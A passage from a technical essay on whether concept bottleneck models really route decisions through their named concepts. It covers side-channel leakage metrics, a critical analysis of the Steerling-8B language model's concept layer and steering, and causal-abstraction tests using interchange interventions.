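| Deep Concept Reasoner | A new logic rule for each input | Applies the rule to the concepts |

Debot and Marra credit the concept residual model to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021). That paper also described how information beyond the named concepts gets into the concept units themselves.

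The concept embedding model is a borderline case. For concept i, with score cᵢ, the head receives the vector

zᵢ = cᵢzᵢ,₁ + (1 − cᵢ)zᵢ,₂

Both zᵢ,₁ and zᵢ,₂ come from the photograph, so even if a user sets the crest score to 1, the head receives a vector that may differ from one crested bird to the next. If the whole vector counts as the concept unit, there is no path around it and the extra information is leakage. Debot and Marra count only the score as the concept, because the labels train only the score to match a human meaning, and they treat the vectors as a side channel. By their definition, the seven points of accuracy that Saralajew and colleagues traced to the vectors came through a side channel.

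The two rule-based models are also easy to misjudge, because a neural network picks or writes the rule after processing the photograph, even though the rule itself mentions only named concepts. If the list contains the rules "always yes" and "always no", the network can make the whole decision by picking one of them, and the concepts play no part.

### Readable inputs and a readable head

Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability that people often conflate. A model has representation interpretability if its output depends only on inputs that people can interpret, here the concepts. It has functional interpretability if people can follow how the head turns its inputs into the output, as they can with a linear layer or a short logic rule.

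A model's arithmetic can be easy to follow even if its decisions don't pass through the named concepts, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose one side-channel neuron encodes the answer and a linear head puts all its weight on that neuron. Anyone can follow the head's arithmetic, but doing so explains nothing about the decision. If a large neural network instead receives the concept units and a side channel that never changes, its arithmetic is opaque, but every difference between two outputs comes from the concepts. Whether decisions pass through the concepts depends only on which inputs the model uses, so the large network meets this condition and the linear head does not.

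The two properties can conflict, as in the lamp example. A linear head is easy to read, but it cannot compute XOR from the concept units, so it needs the side channel to get the answer right. A neural network could compute XOR from those units. A developer who simplifies the head to make the model more transparent may push more of the decision into the side channel.

### The Sidechannel Independence Score

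To measure the dependence, Debot and Marra run a model in two modes. The default mode uses the formula above. Bottleneck mode replaces p(z | x) with p(z), a distribution that does not depend on the input, so x can affect the output only through the concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the proportion of inputs for which both modes give the same decision. A score of 1 means removing the side channel's information never changed a decision.

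This ablates the side channel by removing everything specific to x from it, while the concept units keep their values for x. The simplest choice of p(z) is the average of p(z | x′) over all training inputs x′. In the notation of the previous section, the bottleneck prediction is then the average of Y(x, x′), where Y is a probability. This amounts to running the bypass test with every training input as the second input.

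For a model whose z is a vector, that would require running the head once for every training example. Debot and Marra instead average the vectors and run the head once. With a nonlinear head, this shortcut can give a very different score. Suppose z is 1 for half of all photographs and −1 for the rest, and the head outputs "yes" whenever z² is above 0.5. The head then outputs "yes" for every photograph, even when z is taken from a different one, so averaging the outputs gives a score of 1. The average of z is 0, a value no photograph produces, and the head outputs "no" for it, so averaging the vectors gives a score of 0.

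### Heavy use where the concepts suffice

Debot and Marra tested four of the models in the table, leaving out the hybrid post-hoc model, and added a concept residual model with a linear head. One dataset, CelebA, contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labelled attributes such as "blond hair". The models had to predict "male", "young" and "attractive" from the other attributes, which do not fully determine these three. In the other dataset, MNIST-Addition, a model receives two images of handwritten digits and predicts their sum. The concepts are the two digits, which fully determine the sum. The researchers rounded all concept predictions to 0 or 1 and did not use the task error to adjust them, which left little room for extra information in the concept units.

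Models trained only for accuracy had low independence scores, even the concept residual and concept embedding models on MNIST-Addition. In that task, the concepts are enough to determine the sum, and the neural network in the head could have learned to add the digits. Neither missing concepts nor a simple head explains why these models relied on the side channel, but their training did nothing to discourage it.

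Most of the models with readable heads had no such alternative. They were either accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. The linear head had a separate yes-or-no output for each possible sum, so it faced the same obstacle as in the lamp example. To recognise a sum of 9, the head must accept 0 + 9 and 1 + 8 but reject 0 + 8 and 1 + 9. The two accepted sums use the same four concept units as the two rejected ones, so their scores add up to the same total. The head therefore cannot put both accepted sums above the threshold and both rejected sums below it.

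The output format partly explains the reliance on the side channel. A linear head that instead picked the sum s with the highest score could score each s as s(d₁ + d₂) − s²/2, where d₁ and d₂ are the digits. The correct sum would score highest, so this head would need no side channel.

The Concept Memory Reasoner can represent addition with enough rules, but it did not learn them. When Debot and Marra supplied rules from a decision tree trained on the true digits and sums, the model could reach near-perfect accuracy and near-perfect independence from the side channel. Its earlier dependence had come from the way it learned rules.

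On CelebA, many of the largest weights in the linear head for "young" belonged to unnamed side-channel neurons. Weights alone are weak evidence of reliance, since a large weight on a neuron that hardly varies has little effect. The most accurate of the versions trained with a penalty on side-channel use scored 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without the penalty, so heavy use of the side channel had added almost no accuracy.

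Debot and Marra scored the unpenalised models with the average vector and the penalised ones with a replacement value learned during training. The penalised models' heads were trained with the learned value, but the average vector may be unlike any input the unpenalised models' heads have received. Some of the difference in scores between the two groups may therefore come from the different replacements. This matters most for neural-network heads, which can respond unpredictably to an unfamiliar vector, whereas a linear head turns an average vector into an average logit.

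Zabounidis and colleagues provide firmer numbers for concept residual models, because they disturbed each path separately and measured accuracy. In one test, they gave the head the concept values of another, randomly chosen image and left the side channel unchanged, which is close to the reverse patch of the previous section. In another, they kept the concepts and randomised the side channel.

| Dataset | Normal accuracy | Another image's concepts | Randomised side channel |
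|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, complete concepts | 79% | 75% | 4% |
| Knee X-rays, complete concepts | 72% | 67% | 46% |
| Birds, original noisy labels | 76% | 74% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, groups as concepts | 60% | 59% | 2% |

The most striking result is in the first row, where the model with a side channel lost only four points of accuracy when it received the wrong bird's concepts, but almost all of it when the side channel was randomised. A bottleneck model without a side channel reached 75% on the same birds, so the side channel added only four points. The head learned to rely mainly on the side channel even though it received the true concept labels during training, and these are enough to identify the species 99% of the time.

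The last column may overstate the dependence, because random values can disrupt a head's predictions in ways that another image's values would not. The figures for swapped concepts do not have this problem. Because the X-rays have only four possible grades, even a plain bottleneck model scored 39% on them with another patient's concepts. The baseline for the 46% is therefore 39%, not zero.

When the researchers supplied the true concepts for the birds, accuracy rose from 79% to 93%. Testing only such corrections would suggest that the model decides mainly through its concepts. One possible reason for the contrast with wrong concepts is that correct ones can change the decision where the side channel is uncertain, but wrong ones cannot overturn its confident predictions. However, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) found that, with the complete set of 112 bird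 concepts, supplying true concepts raised the accuracy of concept embedding models only slightly compared with other models, unless their training had included random corrections.

### What the independence score misses

The score counts only changed decisions, so it can miss partial dependence, as in the cardinal example. If removing the side channel lowers a probability from 0.99 to 0.51, that counts as full agreement, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a change.

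Replacing the side channel with its average can hide a failure that users would care about. Suppose a side-channel unit z always repeats the concept c, and the model answers "yes" when 2c + 1.5z − 1 is above zero. Both values are 1 for half of all photographs and 0 for the rest. Replacing z with its average of 0.5 gives 1.75 when c is 1 and −0.25 when c is 0, so every decision stays the same and the score is a perfect 1. Now suppose the concept predictor and the side channel make the same mistake, and a user corrects c from 1 to 0. Because z is still 1, the total is 0.5 and the model still answers "yes". Patching with a real second input would expose the problem, because it would combine c = 0 with z = 1.

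A low score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In the lamp example, the concept units have no effect. If the four combinations of lamps are equally common, the average of z₁ and of z₂ is 0.25, the total is zero and bottleneck mode always answers "no". That matches the default decision half the time, so a model that depends entirely on its side channel scores 0.5. If 80% of the correct answers were "no", the same behaviour would score 0.8. The score should therefore be reported with the agreement that a constant answer would achieve.

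For MNIST-Addition, which has 19 possible sums, Debot and Marra dealt with this imbalance by using "subset" versions of both accuracy and the score. "Subset" usually means that a prediction counts as a match only if all of its yes-or-no outputs match.

Their margin of error is too small. They state that a score of 60% on 1,000 test inputs has a 95% confidence interval of 58 to 62%, and they base this on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance of an error of at least ε on n inputs to

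2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the Hoeffding bound to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043, so the 95% interval runs from about 55.7% to 64.3%. For an error of two points or more, the bound shows only that the chance is at most about 90%. Narrowing the 95% margin to two points would take about 4,600 inputs. Even the correct interval applies only to new inputs of the same kind as the test set.

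### Does the side channel add information or repeat it?

An older measure, the completeness score, comes from Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. It is

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose there are four equally common species, which is two bits of uncertainty. If the concepts narrow the choice to two species and the photograph settles it, C is 1/2. If the photograph adds nothing to the concepts, C is 1.

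Havasi and colleagues estimate C by comparing the model's normal predictions with those it makes when a small extra network predicts z from the concepts. They tested C on bird photographs and on hospital records, where the task was to predict a warning score from concepts such as "severe fever". C rose to 1 as they trained models with more groups of concepts. On the bird photographs, it reached 1 before accuracy with the true concepts peaked. They think this happened because some labels describe parts of the bird hidden in the photograph, and these labels help identify the species with information that a side channel could not obtain.

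Havasi and colleagues also present C as a way to understand how much a model relies on its side channel. Debot and Marra object that C can be high even when the head relies entirely on the side channel, as long as the side channel contains no information beyond the concepts. This happens in the lamp example, where C is 1 because the two concepts determine the answer, but the head ignores both concept units.

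The disagreement arises because the two methods replace z with different values. Havasi and colleagues note that their replacement could be estimated by averaging z over all training examples with the same concept values, but they train the extra network because averaging would be slow. Their replacement removes only the information that the side channel adds to the concepts, while the replacement in the independence score also removes the information that the side channel repeats from them. The matched pairs of photographs in the previous section have the same limitation as Havasi and colleagues' replacement. Different outputs from a matched pair prove that a bypass exists, but identical outputs do not rule out a side channel that copies the concepts and makes corrections ineffective.

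The two measures are more informative together. If C is low, the list of concepts omits something shown in the photograph, and the developer can look for concepts to add. If C is close to 1 but the independence score is low, new concepts will not help, because the side channel repeats the existing ones or combines them in ways the head cannot. The developer then needs a more capable head, or training that discourages use of the side channel.

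## Do the predictions of the language model Steerling-8B pass through its concepts?

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, released Steerling-8B in February 2026. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. The release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026), said the model could trace any token it generates to concepts people can understand. The later technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, states that the architecture "forces every prediction to pass through an additive concept representation".

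Steerling-8B's architecture does not require its predictions to pass through the named concepts. The earlier check of its graph showed that the concept layer only splits the transformer's last internal state into parts that add up to the same state. Experiments are needed to show how much of each decision comes from the named part, and the published ones do not show this.

### How the concept layer works

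Steerling-8B starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and, in each pass, reveals the one it is most confident about, so it does not necessarily write from left to right. At every position, the transformer produces a state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model computes the logit of each token y in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of h and a weight vector W_y. Steerling-8B has a concept layer just before this step.

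A small network reads h and gives each of 33,732 known concepts an activation aᵢ between 0 and 1. The known concepts have names and range from broad topics, such as sport, to matters of style, such as a formal tone. An automated pipeline derived them from millions of documents and labelled the training text with them, a few sentences at a time. A second network gives activations bⱼ to 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels and take shape during training. Each concept also has a learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, and the layer computes

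- k = Σ aᵢKᵢ, the part from known concepts
- u = Σ bⱼUⱼ, the part from unknown concepts
- ε = h − k − u, the residual

The output layer receives k + u + ε, which equals h whatever activations the two networks produce.

The sums leave out a lot, and all of it goes into the residual ε. In the final design, only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones enter the sums at each position. To save memory, Guide Labs also compressed the vectors of the unknown concepts, so u can vary in only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions.

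Guide Labs counts the unknown concepts as part of the concept layer. But these concepts have no names to check them against, so both u and ε are side channels when testing the claim that decisions pass through named concepts.

### What exact attribution proves

Because the output layer is linear, every logit splits into three terms:

ℓ_y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

The first term splits further into one contribution, aᵢKᵢ·W_y, for each known concept. These contributions are exact, and they are the basis for the technical report's claim of faithful attribution.

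The sum is exact for any division of h, including a meaningless one. If someone replaced all the known concepts' vectors with random ones, ε would change to make up the difference, so the three terms would still add up to every logit and the model would write the same text.

Suppose a token's logit is 5, of which 3 comes from known concepts, 1.5 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the residual. If a user edits the known concepts so that they contribute −2, the new logit depends on what happens to the residual.

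| | Known | Unknown | Residual | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| After the edit, residual held fixed | −2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After the edit, residual recomputed | −2 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 5 |

The attribution predicts a drop of 5, which is correct only if the residual ε stays fixed rather than being recomputed by the model. k affects the output both directly and through ε, where it has the opposite sign. Path patching would freeze the route through ε and therefore measure a drop of 5.

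Even that drop is weak evidence of routing. A linear layer responds to any vector added to its input, provided the vector lines up with some token's weights, so the same experiment would appear to succeed with a random direction. It is more informative to measure how much k changes from one text to another, and how much of the change in the output comes from the change in k.

### The concept contribution metric

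Guide Labs measures how much of each prediction the concept layer explains with a metric called concept contribution:

(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The result is an average over many predictions on held-out text. In the example above, it is 4.5/5, or 90%. The release announcement reported over 84% for Steerling-8B, and the technical report gives the figure for three stages of training: the main run of 1.2 trillion tokens, a shorter mid-training run of 150 billion tokens, and post-training, which taught the model to follow instructions.

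| | Main training | Mid-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Overlap of known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Match between concept vectors and labels (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The contribution score can be high even when the named concepts contribute almost nothing, because the metric adds the known and unknown parts together. If a logit of 5 splits into 0.1 known, 4.4 unknown and 0.5 residual, the score is 90%, but only 2% of the logit comes from named concepts.

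Taking absolute values causes another problem. If the known part is 20, the unknown part −20 and the residual 5, the two concept parts cancel and the residual supplies the entire logit, but the metric still puts the concepts' share at 40/45, or 89%.

The metric is also computed for one token's logit at a time, although the model's choice depends on the differences between logits. Suppose "tennis" gets 3 from known concepts, 1.5 from unknown ones and 0.5 from the residual, while "football" gets 3, 1.5 and −0.5. Both tokens score 90%, but "tennis" wins by 1, and that whole margin comes from the residual. This pattern is plausible when concepts are mostly topics, since a concept such as sport raises the logits of both words by similar amounts.

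### The case for the design

Several features of training push the model to rely on its concepts, although nothing in the finished network forces it to. The first is dropout on the residual, ε. Training randomly switched off parts of ε, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% in mid-training, so that the model could not rely on it.

Dropout also lets the language-modelling objective train the concept vectors. If ε always compensated for changes to a known concept's vector, those changes would never alter a prediction, and the objective could not improve the vector. The other main objectives do not adjust these vectors either, yet the vectors clearly learned something. When another language model rated how well the tokens that each vector makes more likely match the concept's label, the average was about 3.7 out of 5. Training must therefore have removed ε, or treated it as fixed, at least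 some of the time.

During training, the concept layer also replaced k, with some probability, with k*, the sum it would have computed from the correct labels. This is meant to prevent training on the language-modelling objective from putting extra information into the activations. The layer could similarly replace the unknown part with its target, h − k*. When it made both replacements, as it always did at the start of training, the labels cancelled because k* + (h − k*) = h. The labels could influence a prediction only when the layer replaced just one of the two parts.

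Another objective penalises overlap between the known and unknown parts by pushing the covariance between them towards zero. The technical report justifies this linear measure by pointing out that the output layer is also linear. But the two parts can have zero covariance and still be dependent. As in the lamp example, an unknown concept that is on when exactly one of two known concepts is on can be uncorrelated with each of them, even though the two together determine it. Overlap was also worst after post-training, when concept contribution was highest.

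Guide Labs tested some of these choices on models with about 1 billion parameters. Reducing the probability of supplying true concepts to zero lowered the label-match rating from about 3.7 to 2.6 and did not improve capability, so the main run kept the probability at 50% or above. Guide Labs later reduced it to zero during mid-training without a similar loss, which suggests that true concepts matter most while the model is first learning the vectors.

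Removing the residual raised concept contribution to 100% by construction but caused the drop on HellaSwag mentioned earlier, from about 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing among the four answers scores 0.25, so the model lost nearly half its margin over guessing. Guide Labs describes the residual as a "small correction term for reconstruction fidelity" in the documentation of the released software, but this loss is large for a small correction. The full-size model scores 0.70 on HellaSwag and may depend on the residual to a different degree.

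### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

The technical report defines a model as inherently interpretable if its training produces five properties:

- Nativeness: the variables named in an explanation take part in computing the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts how far an intervention will move a logit, within a set tolerance.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the interventions in question.
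- Interpretation: the description of each variable accurately states what it encodes.
- Coverage: the variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The report presents these definitions as a guarantee for particular kinds of explanation, not as a claim that people can understand the whole network. They are stricter than most definitions in the field because agreement requires an intervention, so a probe that only recovers a concept would not meet them.

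Steerling-8B meets nativeness only in a formal sense. When the residual ε is recomputed, k is part of the computation but cancels out, like the 3 in 5 + 3 − 3. The report infers from the additive form of a concept bottleneck that the agreement error is zero. In the worked example, the error is zero if the residual is fixed, but 5 if it is recomputed. None of the four interpretability metrics that Guide Labs tracked through training (concept detection, overlap, contribution and label match) compares a predicted change with an observed one.

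Different variables can satisfy the interpretation and coverage conditions, since the known concepts supply the descriptions and the unknown ones can supply most of the coverage. A stricter condition would require the interpretable variables to reach a set level of coverage on their own.

### Does steering show that predictions use the concepts?

Guide Labs also offers steering as a form of control, in which a user amplifies a concept and the model writes about it. The method in the technical report does not edit the concept's activation, so it does not directly test whether the output depends on the concept.

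To amplify concept c, the method scales its vector K_c to length 1 and adds a multiple of it to the transformer's internal state:

new state = old state + γK_c/‖K_c‖

Steering adds a concept's learned vector, K_c, to the model's state in every layer from a chosen one onwards. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* explains that the vector is added only at positions that are still masked, which matches how the model was trained. The state therefore already contains the added direction when it reaches the concept layer. Whether that direction ends up in k, u or ε, the sum is the same, and it makes tokens that line up with K_c more likely. Researchers have steered ordinary language models this way for years, but they have to estimate the direction from the model's activations, whereas Steerling-8B has a learned vector for each concept.

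Suppression combines a negative injection with a direct edit of the output. For each token v that lines up with the concept, it lowers the logit in proportion to the match:

new logit = old logit − s · max(0, W_v·K_c/‖K_c‖)

Tokens that point away from the concept keep their logits, because plain subtraction would raise the logits of unrelated words. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes repairing harmful outputs by first identifying the concepts that drove the output and then suppressing them. If the harmful text disappears, that does not confirm that those concepts drove it, because lowering the logits of words about explosives would reduce talk of explosives even if the model had never used the explosives concept.

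Guide Labs tested amplification on 72 randomly chosen concepts late in the main training run. A language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

| | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but it considerably reduced the quality of the output. It worked poorly for rarer concepts. Roughly a third never activated, however strong the injection, and the technical report attributes this to the lack of injections in the main training run.

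Mid-training therefore included four short phases that trained the model to respond to injected concepts. One objective raised the activation of the injected concept, and a second raised the probability of words typical of that concept. The second objective rewards those words after an injection into the transformer, regardless of how the effect reaches the output. The better scores therefore show that the model learned to respond to injections, but not that the response passes through the concept's activation.

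### An experiment that overrode the activations

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, edited the activations using a function in the released software that replaces chosen activations at every position and every step. They tested the model on medical triage, where it reads a patient's message and should recommend urgent action if there is a hazard. On 132 hazardous cases written by a physician, Steerling-8B recognised 47 hazards and missed 85.

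For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard and set them to various levels. They identified zero as the best setting, the opposite of what the concepts' association with hazards would suggest. Setting these concepts to zero corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made the model miss 25 of the 47 hazards it had previously detected. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 misses and made the model miss 29 of the hazards it had detected, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.84).

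Steerling-8B's concept layer is designed to let through only 32 of its 33,732 concepts, and those few can still have a large effect. Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01, which leaves about 27 active concepts per case, close to the 32 expected. This sparsity does not by itself show that the concepts contribute negligibly to the model's internal state, as they conclude.

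The result for random concepts suggests a different explanation. The average activation was 0.000126, so setting 20 random concepts to zero typically removes a total of about 0.0025, compared with 1 for a single fully active concept. Even this tiny intervention was followed by a changed classification in 55 of the 132 cases. Most of those changes probably came from randomness in how the model generates text. The baseline runs sampled tokens at random, and the researchers mention switching this off only for some experiments on a different model.

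If an override did nothing and the model just produced a new random answer, corrections and losses would be about equally common. The 26 corrections and 29 losses for random concepts fit this well. The 17 corrections and 25 losses for hazard concepts also fit, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The keyword search used to classify the answers adds noise, because a small change in wording can change an answer's classification from recognised hazard to missed hazard.

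The experiment therefore provides little evidence either way. Isolating the effect of the override would require generating text without random sampling, or repeating each case many times with and without the override.

### Fixed or recomputed?

The effect of an override also depends on what the software does with the residual. Basu and colleagues give the formula for the edited known part but not for the residual ε. In Barbiero's 33-line reconstruction of the architecture, one line subtracts the concept vector from the state to get the residual, and the next line adds the same vector back. An override that comes before both lines cancels out. It has an effect only if the code subtracts the original vector and adds the edited one.

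Barbiero's code is a sketch of the model without overrides, so it cannot show which version Guide Labs uses. The published descriptions are also unclear on this point, but a tester could settle it by overriding one active concept in the released model and comparing the logits with those from an unedited pass on the same input. If the logits are identical up to rounding, the software recomputes the residual, and every change that Basu and colleagues observed was noise. If they differ by exactly the amount the attribution predicts, the software holds the residual fixed.

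### Patches that would settle the matter

No published study of Steerling-8B appears to have measured how much of the difference between two outputs passes through the known concepts. The architecture makes this measurement unusually easy. The concept layer comes just before the output layer, which treats each position separately, so no later attention layer can bring back information from other positions. With a linear output layer, the three parts also do not interact.

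A tester would run the model on two prompts, x and x′, and store k, u and ε for the position being predicted. For two competing tokens y and y′, the known concepts' share of the change in the gap between their logits is

(k(x) − k(x′)) · (W_y − W_y′)

The same formula with u or ε gives the other two shares. Suppose the prompts ask for the capitals of France and Italy, and the tokens are "Paris" and "Rome".

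| Gap between "Paris" and "Rome" | Known | Unknown | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt about France | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Prompt about Italy | 1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Change | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

In this invented case, the model answers both questions correctly without using the known concepts to tell them apart. Those concepts may still encode the topic the two texts share, European capitals.

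Patching would then show how often this affects the words the model chooses. The tester would run the bypass test and its reverse, treating k as the concept units, and count how often the chosen token changes. Some pairs of texts should share a topic and others should not, since known concepts could determine the subject of a passage without affecting its next word. For longer passages, both runs would again need the same continuation.

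Guide Labs could also delete the residual, ε, from the full-size model and measure the loss of accuracy. Dropout has already partly prepared the model for this deletion. If the loss were small, the company could leave ε out permanently, and every prediction would pass through the known and unknown concepts by construction. Deleting the unknown concepts, u, as well would leave only the named ones, and the drop in accuracy would show how much of the model's ability depends on information that no one has labelled.

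## Does the output respond to the concept units as their labels imply?

A model can send every decision through its concept units and still use them in ways their labels do not imply. In an earlier example, switching on the crest unit lowered the score for "blue jay", a crested bird. Testing whether the output responds as the labels imply requires a precise statement of what they imply and a way to compare the network's behavior with that statement.

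In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define causal abstraction as a relation between a detailed causal model, such as a neural network, and a simple one with a few variables that people can understand. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if every change to its variables has the same result as the matching change inside the network. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) unify several versions of this idea and note that the field has not agreed which version suits which purpose. Work on neural networks mostly uses the version based on swapping internal values between two inputs.

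### The simple model and its predictions

For a concept bottleneck model, the simple model has a photograph X, a yes-or-no variable Cⱼ for each concept, and an answer Y. Arrows run from X to every concept and from every concept to Y, and there are no others. A rule r gives the answer:

Y = r(C₁, …, C_k)

An alignment connects this model to the network. It assigns each variable its own set of internal values, with no overlap, and translates those values into values of the variable. Here it assigns concept unit j to Cⱼ, and might translate a unit value above 0.5 to "present". Internal values not assigned to any variable, such as those in the early layers of the concept predictor, go into a leftover set.

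An interchange intervention patches some of the network's concept units on one input (the base) with the values they had on another (the source). The tester makes the same swap in the simple model and compares the two answers. In the digit-addition task, suppose the base shows 3 and 5 and the source shows 7 and 1. If the tester takes the first digit from the source, the simple model outputs 7 + 5 = 12, and any other answer from the network is a mismatch. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the two answers agree.

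If the base and the source are the same input, a swap changes nothing and this measure equals ordinary accuracy. If the swap replaces all the concept units, it is the reverse patch of the bypass test, and the simple model predicts the answer for the source. The response claim depends on swaps that replace only some of the concept units.

The tester also has to decide where the simple model gets its concept values. Rounding the units' own values isolates how the rest of the network uses the units, because any mismatch must then come from that part of the network. If the values come from the photographs' labels instead, a mismatch may be due to an error in the concept predictor, such as the crest unit outputting 0.95 for a scarlet tanager, which has no crest.

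The rule r is harder to obtain. For digit addition, it is ordinary arithmetic. For the bird photographs, the natural source is the table of attributes for each species, but changing one of the 112 attributes usually produces a combination that belongs to no species, so the simple model has no answer to compare. A tester can instead check whether the scores change in the expected direction. For example, giving a bird a crest should raise the scores of crested species relative to similar species without one.

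### Two concepts that always agree

Suppose a model should answer "cardinal" when a bird has both a crest (c₁) and a red bill (c₂), that is, c₁ AND c₂. In the data, every bird has either both features or neither. The concept units are always right, but the head uses only the crest unit. Its ordinary accuracy is still 100%. The tester takes a cardinal, with units (1, 1), and a gull, with units (0, 0), and swaps one unit at a time between them.

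| Base | Unit taken from the other bird | Units after the swap | Simple model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | Crest | (0, 1) | No | No |
| Cardinal | Bill | (1, 0) | No | Yes |
| Gull | Crest | (1, 0) | No | Yes |
| Gull | Bill | (0, 1) | No | No |

The network's answer matches the simple model's in two of the four cases, an interchange intervention accuracy of 50%. The same swaps can also show which rule the head follows. The rules "crest and red bill", "crest or red bill" and "crest" fit the photographs equally well, but only "crest" correctly predicts the network's answer in all four cases.

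The score depends heavily on which pairs the tester draws. If 90% of the photographs show birds with neither feature and the tester picks pairs at random, the two birds differ in only 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Half of those swaps fail, so the accuracy is 91%, even though the head ignores the bill completely. A useful report therefore gives the accuracy for swaps that change a concept's value separately from the accuracy for swaps that don't.

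If no bird in the data has a crest without a red bill, the head could not have learned how to handle that combination. As with other patches, this is a reason for caution when the test is about how the model handles ordinary photographs. But a user who corrects one concept by hand creates the same kind of combination. If the user sets the bill unit to 0 and the answer stays "cardinal", the correction has failed, even if the gap in the data explains why.

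Swaps also do not cover every correction, because they use only values that some input produces. A user may set a soft unit to exactly 0 or 1, which the unit never reaches by itself. Lorenz and Tull describe interchange interventions as weaker than interventions that can set a variable to any value. A test of corrections should therefore write the same values into the units as the user's interface does.

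### Why the labels matter

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example of a network that fails the test under one alignment and passes it under another. It computes p AND q from two inputs that are 0 or 1, using two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose the tester matches h₁ with p and h₂ with q. The base input has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source input has p = 1 and q = 1. Replacing h₁ with its value from the source should change the output to "true", but the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the output stays "false".

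The weights amount to a rotation by 20 degrees. When the researchers rotate the hidden values back, they recover p and q, and every swap succeeds. They call the first result spurious because the variables in an ordinary network need not line up with individual units.

In a concept bottleneck model, each concept unit is labeled with the concept it is meant to represent. Suppose a developer had trained h₁ and h₂ as the concept units for p and q. Rounding each unit at 0.5 recovers both concepts on every input. Task accuracy and concept accuracy are both 100%, and there is no path around the units. Of the 32 possible single-unit swaps, 30 match the simple model. One of the two failures is the swap described above. The other starts from p = 1, q = 1 and takes h₂ from p = 0, q = 1. Since q is 1 in both inputs, the swap should not change the answer, but the sum falls from 1.88 to 1.54 and the answer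 flips. This happens because information about p leaks into h₂. When q is 1, h₂ is 1.28 if p is 1 and 0.94 if p is 0.

A rotation would hide this fault from the tester but not from the user, who reads and edits the units as they are. The abstraction holds exactly only if the head treats all unit values that translate to "present" alike. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) calls such a set of values a fiber. With soft units, 0.8 and 0.9 usually belong to the same fiber, and a head that gives different answers for them breaks the abstraction.

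*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) explains why a tester must decide what counts as an intervention before running the experiment. In an invented dialogue, Sofia claims that A causes B and predicts what will happen if Omar intervenes on B. When the result disagrees, Sofia replies that Omar must have changed A as well, and she accepts the experiment only once the result fits. The paper proves that if a model's own predictions determine what counts as an intervention, no experiment can refute a model that fits the data collected without interventions. Labelling the concept units avoids this problem because overwriting the crest unit then counts as changing the crest, and a tester who gets the wrong result cannot decide afterwards that the crest was represented elsewhere.

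### Can a flexible mapping make any network fit?

If the tester may choose the mapping freely, the test loses almost all its meaning. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some invertible map from a network's internal values to the variables of the simple model will make practically any network match any algorithm. The theorem makes five assumptions:

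- The possible inputs are countable, as digital images and texts are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because no two inputs share a state, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from its state and arrange the states so that each swap produces one that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The resulting perfect match comes from the map, not from how the network computes its answers.

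The researchers also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences like the Mary-and-John example and an algorithm with one internal variable, the order in which the two names appear. Their most flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random, untrained weights. They could also match the algorithm to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task. They followed a larger model through training, and with a linear map the match became nearly perfect only at the end of training.

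The flexible maps worked on new sentences, but their one visible weakness was low accuracy when those sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training. Testing a map on new names or new kinds of input is therefore a partial defence. Sutter and colleagues do not think it settles the matter, and recommend deciding case by case whether there is reason to assume a linear map.

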